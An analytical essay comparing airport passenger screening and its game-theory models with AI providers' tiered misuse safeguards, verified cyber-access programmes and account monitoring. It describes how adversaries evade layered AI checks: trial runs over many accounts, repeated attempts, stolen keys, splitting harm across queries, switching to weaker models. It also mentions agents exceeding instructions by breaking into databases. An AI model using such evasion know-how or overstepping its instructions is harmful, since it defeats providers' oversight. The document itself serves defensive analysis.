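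Scanning the remaining bags may still be worthwhile despite the low return per dollar, because in this example they include 63% of attackers' bags. Jacobson and colleagues (2005) added deterrence to the analysis and concluded that the value of scanning every bag depends on how far it reduces the number of attempted attacks, which is also hard to observe.

Scoring can also shorten queues. Butler and Poole (2002) proposed dividing passengers into people who had passed extensive background checks, other low-risk passengers and high-risk passengers. Bags would go through up to three layers of equipment, so the slowest machines would handle fewer of them. INFORMS reports that this system increased throughput and missed about as many threats as scanning every bag with explosives detectors.

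Sometimes a precaution causes so little delay that it can be applied to everyone, without a risk score. In a trial at several US airports, Barnett and colleagues (2001) tested removing the bags of every passenger who failed to board. This delayed one flight in seven by about seven minutes, an average of one minute per flight, although airlines had predicted widespread delays.

Barnett (2004) concluded that prescreening could improve security under three conditions: selectees get a more intensive search than before, other passengers get one at least as intensive as before, and the share of selectees doesn't fall. PreCheck breaks the second condition because its members get a lighter search. It can still help if officers use the time they save to search other people better.

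A lighter lane is safe only while few attackers can get into it. Suppose, in the earlier example, that 5% of attackers get into PreCheck and that its search catches 30% of them instead of 40%. Overall detection falls by 0.5 percentage points. If 65% of attackers still go through the ordinary lane, the airport can make up for this by raising that lane's detection rate by about 0.8 points. But if half of all attackers got into PreCheck and only 20% went through the ordinary lane, the airport would have to raise the ordinary lane's rate by 25 points.

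### Objections to scoring people

A common objection to risk scores is that they repeat their mistakes. If an airport searches a random 5% of passengers, someone who takes 20 flights a year can expect one search. If a score wrongly marks that person as a risk, they may be searched on all 20. Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because of a name on a watch list. Secure Flight reduces such errors by asking for a date of birth, and travellers can apply to have a mistake corrected. These measures help only with mistaken identity, not with someone whose travel habits resemble a terrorist's.

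Scoring can also be unfair to some groups. CAPPS was meant to be more impartial than airline staff, but software can still use demographic information or something closely related to it. Searching a group more often will also uncover more offences in it, even if its members are no more likely to commit them. A system that learns from those results may then rate the group as even riskier. An airport can correct for this by comparing offences per search instead of total offences, but only if it also searches enough people with low scores.

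The privacy objection is strongest when people have no choice about giving up their data, as with CAPPS II. PreCheck avoids part of this objection because applicants volunteer. But joining isn't equally easy for everyone, since it requires a fee, documents and a clean enough record. Those who can't join wait in the slower line, even though most of them are no more dangerous than members.

The best reply to all three objections is that a fuller search is a mild consequence. A harmless passenger loses some time and dignity but can still make the journey, which a ban would prevent. A weak score can therefore justify a fuller search but not a ban, just as a single flag rarely justifies suspending an AI account.

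### Scores for AI accounts

AI providers also use signals of both suspicion and trust. Anthropic includes "account trust signals" in its work to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It hasn't published a list of these signals or a measure of how much they help.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter set of limits that it can turn on for accounts it considers high risk. OpenAI says that with these limits on, the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. The company can also add monitoring, invite the user to apply for verified access, restrict the account's access to the most capable models, or ban the account.

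When a business builds products on OpenAI's models, one user's behaviour can affect all the others. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary suspension of the whole organisation. If the business labels each user's traffic with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security work. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they took software apart to study it, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. The article also describes a wave of complaints about closed accounts on 8 November, including some from people who said they had done nothing unusual. OpenAI hadn't explained the closures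 when the article appeared, so they can't be used to estimate how often it closes accounts by mistake.

Users can often escape a bad score by opening a new account, but a good score that depends on proof of identity is much harder to replace. Providers therefore have a reason to treat unknown accounts cautiously and relax their checks for people who identify themselves, as PreCheck does.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

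Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cybersecurity checks on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. It has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Who can join | Work it is meant to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences, exploit development |
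| Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |

An individual applicant provides a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and those who want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of it, such as professional certifications or a record of published vulnerabilities. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

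Members also give up some privacy after they join. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and people may review exchanges that its systems flag. This can be a serious drawback for a security team, whose conversations may describe unfixed weaknesses. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can keep it, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data on systems they control.

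The programme changes only the cybersecurity checks. Biology checks stay in place, as do bans on extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses. Anthropic warns that members may still find some permitted work blocked.

Legitimate defenders may still not qualify. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force an organisation to share its access, a risk that depends partly on the country where the organisation operates. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These judgements concern an applicant's circumstances and don't imply wrongdoing.

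### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, after finding that its restrictions hindered good-faith security work. In April, it announced plans to expand it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that clear criteria and automated identity checks are fairer than the company choosing by hand who gets to defend themselves.

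The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that need to run more advanced tests, and is generally closed to individuals.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to the same request can depend on the user's access. When a user asks for code that exploits a published vulnerability, the standard GPT-5.5 refuses, while the same model with trusted access writes the code. When the user asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack. The request doesn't show that the user owns the website, so the provider is relying mainly on what it knows about the user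 and on their promise to attack only systems they have permission to test.

Individuals have to pass a government ID check and protect their accounts with a physical security key. Approval relaxes the checks on only some models. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI relaxes them on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but not on the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red.

OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical problem in the verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people who should never have qualified.

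Screening also seems to reject some legitimate applicants. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check but still being turned down, although Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. This is only one person's account, but OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant may have little chance of getting the decision corrected.

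### How verified access differs from PreCheck

Both kinds of programme reduce friction for people who share personal information, and both keep some checks in place. They differ most in what members are allowed to do. A PreCheck passenger gets a lighter search for the same forbidden items, but a verified security tester may receive working attack code, which is more like letting a police officer carry a gun through the checkpoint. Because admitting the wrong person is more dangerous in the second case, an AI provider needs stricter checks on who joins.

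The TSA learns little about a PreCheck passenger after the flight, whereas a provider that retains data can examine months of a member's conversations for signs of misuse. An exemption from retention protects the member's secrets but removes much of the evidence the provider would need to investigate a misused account.

PreCheck approves travellers individually, but a provider that approves an organisation may be trusting dozens of employees whom it has never checked itself.

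#### Stolen accounts

Someone who steals a PreCheck member's identity still has to appear in person with convincing documents, but a thief who takes over a verified AI account can send thousands of requests from another country.

In the example at the start of this section, a request from a verified professional had a 0.02% chance of being harmful, and the refusal threshold was 0.1%. The provider should therefore keep answering only while thieves send less than about 0.08% of these requests, or 1 in 1,250. If a thief sends 100 times as many requests as an average member, the programme reaches that limit when about one account in 125,000 is stolen. A single stolen account would put a programme with a few thousand members over the limit.

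These numbers are invented, and monitoring could catch such a heavy user quickly, but they help explain why both companies put so much effort into account security. The physical key that OpenAI requires holds a credential that can't be copied to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key will work. It will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. In an earlier description of its safeguards, Anthropic reported paying outside companies to search black markets for leaked credentials.

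None of this fully protects an account if malware takes over the member's computer after they sign in. OpenAI plans for trusted accounts being compromised, so it keeps monitoring members after approving them.

#### Insiders

A security key doesn't stop a legitimate member from misusing their access. An employee could use approved access to attack a former employer, or pass the model's answers to someone else. For Red Team Access, Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring background checks and limiting the number of users. But organisations attest to their own background checks and other security controls, so the protection depends partly on their honesty and competence. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies automatically to every user, including people who do no security work.

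Contractors can be a weak point too. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that a group on the chat service Discord reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. If this account is right, the group bypassed the vetting that Anthropic applied to its partners.

### What providers have measured

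The best published results concern how useful the programmes are to defenders. In OpenAI's tests, with Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of tasks that required writing code to demonstrate a vulnerability, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of simulated attacks, up from 7.4%. The model fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced requests, which OpenAI presents as evidence that the remaining limits work.

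These figures show that verification removes many refusals, but a thief or dishonest member with the same access would presumably get the same help. The figures are also out of date for most Daybreak Blue members, because OpenAI now applies its standard checks to Astra unless the member's organisation also has approval for Daybreak Red.

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its identity checks to prevent all misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often verified members misuse their access, how many accounts thieves have taken over, or how many legitimate applicants the companies turn away. Without the first two figures, outsiders can't tell whether a verified account is safer than an unknown one, or by how much.

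The companies can find out more easily than the TSA could. They can review a sample of members' stored conversations, including ones that no check has flagged, and compare the rate of misuse with that of ordinary accounts doing similar work. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a member had permission to attack a system, which often isn't clear from the conversation. They could settle some of these cases by asking the system's owner.

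## How adversaries find and use the lighter check

A system that checks some people lightly gives an adversary a reason to find out who they are. At an airport, an adversary can find out just by taking a flight, because passengers notice when an officer unpacks their bags. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that a terrorist group could use this knowledge to make screening with a risk score less effective than screening without one.

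### The Carnival Booth argument

The group sends a member on an ordinary flight without a weapon. If the airport selects that member for the fuller search, the group tries someone else. Once it finds a member whom the airport consistently does not select, it sends that person on the attack.

In the paper's main example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. The fuller search catches 75% of attackers and the ordinary one catches 25%. If the airport picks the whole 8% at random, its chance of stopping an attacker is

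0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

If the airport picks 6% of passengers by risk score and 2% at random, its chance of catching the attacker is 26% plus half the probability that the score selects the attacker. The score beats random selection if it selects more than 6% of attackers, which even a crude score might do. But trial runs push that probability towards zero. The airport's chance then falls to 26%, because it uses three-quarters of its thorough searches on people the group won't send.

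Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated the process, with 7,000 attacks for each setting. The simulated airport searched the passengers with the highest scores on each flight. A member's chance of being searched therefore depended partly on who else was flying, so one trip without a search was weak evidence of a low score. If the group waited until a member had made four trips without a search, the airport stopped fewer attackers than it would have with random selection, and after six such trips the score was useless.

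Making the score more accurate hardly changed these results, but they leave out how many members the group has to try, which does depend on accuracy. In one version, attackers averaged 50 points out of 100 and the public 30. In a more accurate version, they averaged 70 and 20. With the standard deviation of 20 that the researchers used, roughly 7 in 10 attackers would fall below the cut-off in the first version but only about 1 in 6 in the second, so a small group might have no suitable member.

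The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Passengers can tell whether the airport has selected them.
- A person's score stays much the same from one trip to the next.
- The group has plenty of members, and selecting one doesn't make the system more likely to select the others.
- Trial runs cost little, and an unarmed member doesn't risk arrest.
- The group will attack however poor its chances are.

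Chakrabarti and Strauss defend several of these. For example, they cite press reports that the hijackers of 11 September had practised on the flights they later attacked. But they don't discuss whether a group might lose its nerve.

### When a trial run discourages an attacker

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied with a model of an attacker who can lose their nerve. The chance that an attacker gets a weapon on board is

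success = (1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*)(1 − *p*₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C* | Chance that the risk score selects the attacker |
| *r* | Share of low-scoring passengers whom the airport selects at random |
| *p*₁ | Chance that the ordinary search stops the attacker |
| *p*₂ | Chance that the fuller search stops the attacker |

The part before the plus sign covers an attacker who gets only the ordinary search, and the part after it covers one who gets the fuller search. The model also has a deterrence threshold, *T*, the lowest chance of success the attacker will accept.

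In their example, *C* is 60%, *p*₁ is 20%, *p*₂ is 85%, *r* is zero and *T* is 25%. Without a trial run, a lone attacker's chance of success is

0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 41%

This is above 25%, so the attacker goes ahead. With a trial run, there is a 60% chance that the airport selects the attacker, who then knows that an attack would have only a 15% chance of success and gives up. There is a 40% chance that the airport doesn't select the attacker, who then goes ahead with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%. The 9-point drop comes from the cases in which a selected attacker would have gone ahead and succeeded.

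The trial run also cuts the airport's chance of catching the attacker in the act from 59% to 8%. With a trial run, the attacker usually goes home and can look for another target.

Martonosi's thesis proves that, in this model, a lone attacker can never improve their chances with a trial run. But the proof assumes that attackers won't take a trial run unless their chance of success, judged in advance, is at least *T*. This is hard to justify when attackers lose almost nothing by taking one, as the thesis also assumes. Suppose *T* is 50%. Without a trial run, the attacker's 41% chance is too low and there is no attack. If a trial run shows that they will face only the ordinary search, their chance rises to 80% and they go ahead. The overall chance of a successful attack then rises from zero to 32%.

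Groups have a further advantage. In the original example, if the system scores two members independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one avoids selection. This gives the group a 51% chance of success, compared with 41% without a trial run. The reply to Carnival Booth therefore works best against a lone attacker or a group whose members the system can link to one another.

Even with independent members, trial runs can either help a group of attackers or lead it to give up. Martonosi gives an example with five members, a fuller search that stops only half of attackers, and a group that attacks only if its chance of success is at least 55%. When the score selects 30% of attackers, trial runs raise the chance of a successful attack from 71% to 79%. When it selects 80%, a group that considers trial runs gives up, although an attacker who didn't consider them would have gone ahead with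 a 56% chance of success.

### Improving the check that everyone gets

The earlier formula for risk scores gives the chance of stopping an attacker. In this model's symbols, and without random selection, it becomes

*Q* = *p*₁ + *C*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Martonosi and Barnett's rough guesses are 50% for *C*, 20% for *p*₁ and 50% for *p*₂, which makes *Q* 35%. Raising each part by 5 percentage points has these effects:

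| Improvement | Gain in *Q* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with the fuller search improving equally | 5 points |
| Fuller search alone | 2.5 points |
| Risk score | 1.5 points |

Improving the ordinary search gains the most because the fuller search includes it, so a better metal detector helps with both groups of passengers. If the improvement didn't carry over to the fuller search, it would gain only 2.5 points, the same as improving the fuller search alone. These figures assume equal improvements, and some improvements may be much cheaper than others.

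Chakrabarti and Strauss argue the opposite side but make the same recommendation. In their example with random selection, raising the ordinary search's detection rate from 25% to 40% would increase overall detection from 29% to 42.8%.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the ordinary search is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which protects every exchange whether or not the first stage escalates it. Anthropic's early tests showed that this training is weak against jailbreaks, so it has plenty of room for improvement. A better first-stage check is more like a better risk score, because it mainly determines which exchanges reach the second stage.

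Deterrence can make a better search more valuable. Martonosi and Barnett suppose that groups differ in the lowest chance of success they would accept, with these thresholds spread evenly between 25% and 75%. When *Q* is 35%, an attack has a 65% chance of success, which 80% of groups would accept. Raising *Q* to 40% lowers the chance of success to 60%, which only 70% of groups would accept. The overall chance of a successful attack therefore falls by 10 points, from 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% to 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If every group would accept a 10% chance, the same improvement in detection would deter no one and lower the overall chance by only 5 points.

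### Trial runs on AI services

An attacker can use several AI accounts the way a terrorist group uses several members. Suppose a provider gives suspicious accounts a stricter check, and its risk score flags 60% of accounts opened for misuse. Someone with five independent accounts has a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance that at least one gets the lighter check. With the detection rates from the airport example, their chance of success is 0.92 × 0.80 = 74%.

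The result depends heavily on whether the provider can link the accounts. The table shows the chance that at least one account gets the lighter check.

| Number of accounts | Independent | Half linked | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 92% | 40% |

"Half linked" is based on a middle case in Martonosi's thesis. If all the earlier accounts got the stricter check, the next has an 80% chance of getting it too, midway between 60% for independent accounts and 100% for fully linked ones. Ten half-linked accounts are about as useful to an adversary as five independent ones, so partial linking does little to stop adversaries if accounts are free.

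Many AI cascades sort exchanges instead of accounts, and users usually can't see whether the first stage has escalated anything. This removes one of the conditions for Carnival Booth. But an unarmed passenger on a trial run learns only which search they get, whereas an AI user can send the harmful request itself and see whether the model answers, so a successful test is also a successful attack. If a strict check stopped 85% of attempts and each attempt were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of ten attempts got through. Real attempts are less independent, because a check that stops a request once will probably stop it again.

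Failure also costs the user much less. If success is worth *V* to an attacker and failure costs them *F*, they should go ahead when their chance of success is greater than

*T* = *F*/(*F* + *V*)

A threshold of 25% means that an attacker would lose a third as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. If they would lose only an account worth a hundredth of that gain, the threshold is about 1%. The 15% chance that discouraged Martonosi and Barnett's attacker would then be well worth taking.

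#### What providers have seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an AI developer that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. The developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

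The report also describes how Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Stronger checks that push adversaries to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help prevent or cause a pandemic. The company doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with lighter safeguards, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. But when adversaries move to a competitor's model that is just as capable, stronger checks by one provider achieve much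 less.

These cases show that some adversaries compare safeguards and choose the weaker ones. They include only activity that Anthropic detected and chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how often trial runs succeed or how many people safeguards deter.

### Making trial runs costly again

Martonosi and Barnett's argument would apply better to AI if trial runs cost adversaries more, revealed less to them or put them at more risk. Providers can try to bring this about by charging more for accounts, banning users, linking related accounts and limiting the feedback users get.

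#### Account costs

If the risk score picks out a share *C* of misusers' accounts, an adversary who opens independent accounts one at a time needs an average of 1/(1 − *C*) accounts to find one with the lighter check. The average is 2.5 accounts if the score picks out 60% of misusers' accounts, and 20 if it picks out 95%. If accounts are free, the difference is a minor nuisance. If each account costs $50 in fees and false documents, the better score raises the average cost from $125 to $1,000. Account costs therefore make accurate scoring more useful, although they also burden legitimate users.

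Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access, and bans accounts that fail. But criminals can automate part of the work of passing such checks. One group in Anthropic's report got past automated identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then stored the verified accounts for later use.

Attackers can avoid the cost altogether by using stolen access. A hacktivist campaign described in the same report ran for a month entirely on other people's API keys, the codes that let software use a model. The victims paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from them.

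#### Bans

A ban deters only if the account is hard to replace. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In another case, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude. The operators returned within days and were using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

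A provider can make trial runs riskier by acting on all of an adversary's accounts at once. If a trial run fails, the adversary could then lose every account they have prepared, including those that had been getting the lighter check.

#### Linking accounts

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together. If a provider could link all of an adversary's accounts, five would be no more useful than one, as the table shows. The provider could also treat one failed attempt as a warning about all the others.

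Accounts that look related may not belong to the same person. Anthropic found one account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that treated those customers as one user could blame a student for someone else's weapons research. Linking people also requires more information about them, and Martonosi notes that the same need in airport scoring raises civil liberties questions.

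#### Less informative feedback

Adversaries learn less from a trial run if they can't tell what caused a refusal or a ban. From a visible fallback, for example, they can infer that a classifier fired. A provider can give the same brief explanation for several kinds of refusal, or wait before banning an account so that the user can't connect the ban to a particular query.

A vague explanation makes it harder for a legitimate user to appeal or clear up a misunderstanding, and a delayed ban lets the adversary continue in the meantime. Delay suits misuse that does harm slowly better than it suits a request that might help someone build a weapon. Some feedback is also unavoidable, because an adversary who gets a useful answer knows that the attempt worked.

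### When the system reveals the tier

An adversary can sometimes learn which check they will get without a trial run. In 2012, the aviation blogger John Butler pointed out that the barcodes on US boarding passes showed, unencrypted, whether a PreCheck member would get the lighter search. PreCheck unpredictably sent some members through ordinary screening, but passengers could find out before the flight by reading the barcode.

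This kind of leak is worse than a trial run because it also defeats random selection. Suppose an attacker knows from trial runs that they have a low score, but the airport still searches 10% of such passengers thoroughly. With the earlier detection rates, their chance of success is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 73.5%

If the boarding pass reveals in advance which search a passenger will get, an attacker can stay home on any day they would get the fuller one. They then have an 80% chance of success on the day they attack, and the random searches never catch them. Airlines could prevent this by encrypting the information, and airports could wait until passengers reach the checkpoint to decide who gets the fuller search.

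An AI service may reveal its tiers through differences users can see, such as longer delays for escalated exchanges or error messages that name a particular check. Providers can reduce these differences by standardising messages and response times, but making every answer as slow as an escalated one would delay most users just to hide the tiers.

A provider can't always hide who gets lighter checks, and sometimes it shouldn't. Verified security professionals, for example, need to know which work the provider allows, so a trusted access programme depends on admitting the right people rather than on secrecy.

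### Harm spread over many queries

Adversaries can also get the lighter check by making each query look harmless. The danger may then appear only in the pattern across queries, as with a network of dating apps that Anthropic found in April 2026. The company behind the apps told users they were talking to real people, but Claude was playing more than 4,700 of the characters. In two weeks, these characters wrote about 2.4 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it.

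Better checks on individual exchanges have limited value here because each exchange may contain only very weak evidence, though many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose 1 in 100,000 accounts belongs to someone planning serious harm, and such accounts are twice as likely as others to ask a certain type of question. One such question raises the probability of harm only to 0.002%. If each question were independent evidence of the same strength, seven would raise it to about 0.13%, just above the 0.1% refusal threshold from the earlier example, and ten would raise it to about 1%.

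In practice, a toxicology student may ask all ten questions for one essay, so treating each question as independent evidence would produce many false alarms. Counting repeated radiation alarms from one container of ceramic tiles as separate evidence is the same mistake. A check across conversations has to account for which combinations of questions are unusual for legitimate users, not just how many questions are suspicious.

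Detecting divided work also requires knowing which conversations belong together. If someone spreads the ten questions over ten accounts that the provider can't link, each account still has only a 0.002% probability of harm. Linking is therefore as important here as it is for discouraging trial runs.

Anthropic found something similar when it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had identified the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. High-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in how they organised the AI's work rather than in their technical skill.

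#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Checks across conversations require a provider to keep data. Anthropic began keeping it for 30 days with Fable 5. Many businesses prefer zero data retention, where the provider checks each exchange and then discards it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that require data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose 30 days.

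Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores its exchanges with Claude in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen an account.
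3. If they find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security staff investigate.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can't read the conversations. The system can also detect AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

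The arrangement suits a company that wants to catch a thief, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving agent. The company's staff know who should be doing what, so they can often answer questions that Anthropic couldn't, such as whether someone had permission to run a security test. But they also have to handle the alerts, and a company without enough trained people may leave a real warning unread.

Sending alerts to the customer is much less suitable when the customer is the adversary. This is a realistic risk, since the covert biology platform in Anthropic's threat report used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. Anthropic therefore needs to decide carefully which organisations qualify and keep running checks on individual exchanges.

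Keeping each customer's data separate may also make it harder to detect work that an adversary has divided among several customers' accounts. In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't say whether the system can compare patterns between customers, and it doesn't give the system's miss rate or false positive rate. No single provider can see the whole pattern if an adversary uses several companies' models. The dating-app company used Claude to write the characters' messages and other companies' models to produce pictures and suggest replies for the human staff. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies only after it had uncovered the operation.

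## Random checks and planning against an adversary who adapts

An adversary who finds a way to receive only the lighter check can keep using it as long as the provider escalates only high-scoring exchanges. If the provider also escalates some low-scoring exchanges at random, nobody can be sure of avoiding the second stage. Random checks also let the provider estimate how much misuse the first stage misses. Checks made only for that estimate can run overnight on idle servers.

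### The square-root rule

Random checks needn't be equally frequent for everyone. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) works out the best rates for checking people to find one offender in a large population. Press came across the method while looking for a way to sample long DNA sequences (*Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings*, 2009).

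The derivation, which *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* also sets out, is short. Suppose person *i* is the offender with probability *p*ᵢ, and each check falls on person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. If person *i* is the offender, finding them takes 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average. The expected number of checks is therefore

Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

The screener chooses the values of *q*ᵢ, which must add up to 1. Checking person *i* slightly more often lowers the sum at a rate of *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ². At the best allocation this rate is the same for everyone, since otherwise the screener could lower the sum by moving some checks from one person to another. It follows that

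*q*ᵢ = √*p*ᵢ / Σ√*p*ⱼ

Someone 10,000 times as risky as another person should get only 100 times as many checks. If 100 people in a population of a million are each 10,000 times as risky as any of the others, the offender is about equally likely to be inside or outside that group.

| How the screener chooses | Share of checks on the risky 100 | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
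| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 1% | 510,000 |
| Riskiest first, each person once | The first 100 checks | 250,000 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring risk, because half of the checks fall repeatedly on the same 100 people. If the offender is someone else, finding them takes about two million checks.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the screener keeping no record of past checks. A screener who records whom they have cleared never repeats a check and needs only half as many checks as the square-root rule. The rule also requires accurate risk estimates and a check that always recognises the offender. Press relaxes the last condition and shows that if a check recognises person *i* with probability *s*ᵢ, the best rate is proportional to √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ). Someone whom the check would recognise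 only a quarter of the time should therefore get twice as many checks as someone equally risky whom it would always recognise. This formula treats each check as independent, but a disguise that works once will probably work again. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* called the independence assumption naive.

Another commenter made the more basic objection that an airport wants to stop a bomber before the plane leaves, so if it can search only 50 passengers on a flight, it should search the 50 riskiest. Likewise, the general rule of escalating where the expected gain is greatest still applies when a single AI answer could do serious harm. The square-root rule is better suited to finding accounts that misuse a service over months. A provider can remember which accounts it has cleared, but those results gradually become less reliable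 because a thief may take over an account later.

### An attacker who chooses where to strike

Game models differ from Press's in that the attacker reacts to the checks. The screener first commits to random checking rates. The attacker learns these rates, but not who will be picked next, and chooses the most promising way to get through.

Suppose the first stage has scored 1,000 biology exchanges and 10,000 coding exchanges as safe, and the provider can afford 1,000 second-stage checks on them. Each check catches 80% of the harmful exchanges it examines. A successful attack is worth 8 to the attacker in biology and 5 in coding, and costs the provider the same amount. If the provider checks a share *a* of the biology exchanges and a share *b* of the coding exchanges, the attacker's expected gain is

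- 8(1 − 0.8*a*) from a biology attack
- 5(1 − 0.8*b*) from a coding attack

| Policy | Biology checked | Coding checked | Gain from biology | Gain from coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| All checks on biology | 100% | 0% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Attacker indifferent | 50% | 5% | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The attacker chooses the option with the larger gain in each row. When every check goes to biology, the attacker switches to coding and expects a gain of 5.0. Moving some checks to coding makes coding less attractive, and the provider should keep moving them until both options are worth the same to the attacker. If the provider moved more, the attacker would return to biology.

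The improvement from 5.0 to 4.8 is small because there are so many coding exchanges to cover. Even doubling the number of checks would reduce the attacker's gain only to 4.4. Misjudging what the attacker wants can raise that gain by far more than these checks reduce it. If a biology attack is actually worth 20, the attacker gains 12 under the policy in the last row. A provider that knew the true value would check 94% of biology exchanges and limit the attacker's gain to about 5.

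#### Screening games for airports

In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using software to randomise where it placed security checkpoints (Schneier on Security, *Randomness at Airport Security*, 2007). *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) presents a more general model for passenger screening, developed with the TSA. In the model, the attacker chooses when to arrive, which category of passenger to pose as, and a method of attack, such as explosives worn on the body. Some attackers have fewer options because they can't change the risk level the TSA has given them.

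The airport screens each category with a random mix of teams, where a team is a combination of devices such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector. For a given category and method,

chance of detection = Σ (share of the category that team *t* screens) × (chance that team *t* detects the method)

A linear programme then finds the shares that give the airport the best result against the attacker's best response, within the capacity of each device. This extends the two-group example to more groups and to several kinds of check and attack.

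The solution may assign a fractional number of passengers to a team, such as 2.8. The airport then has to choose at random among whole-number assignments that average 2.8, which the limits on devices sometimes make impossible. Brown and colleagues prove that finding the best workable plan is computationally hard in general, but their approximate method matched the theoretical best in their tests. This problem would barely affect an AI provider, because it can make a separate random draw for each of millions of exchanges.

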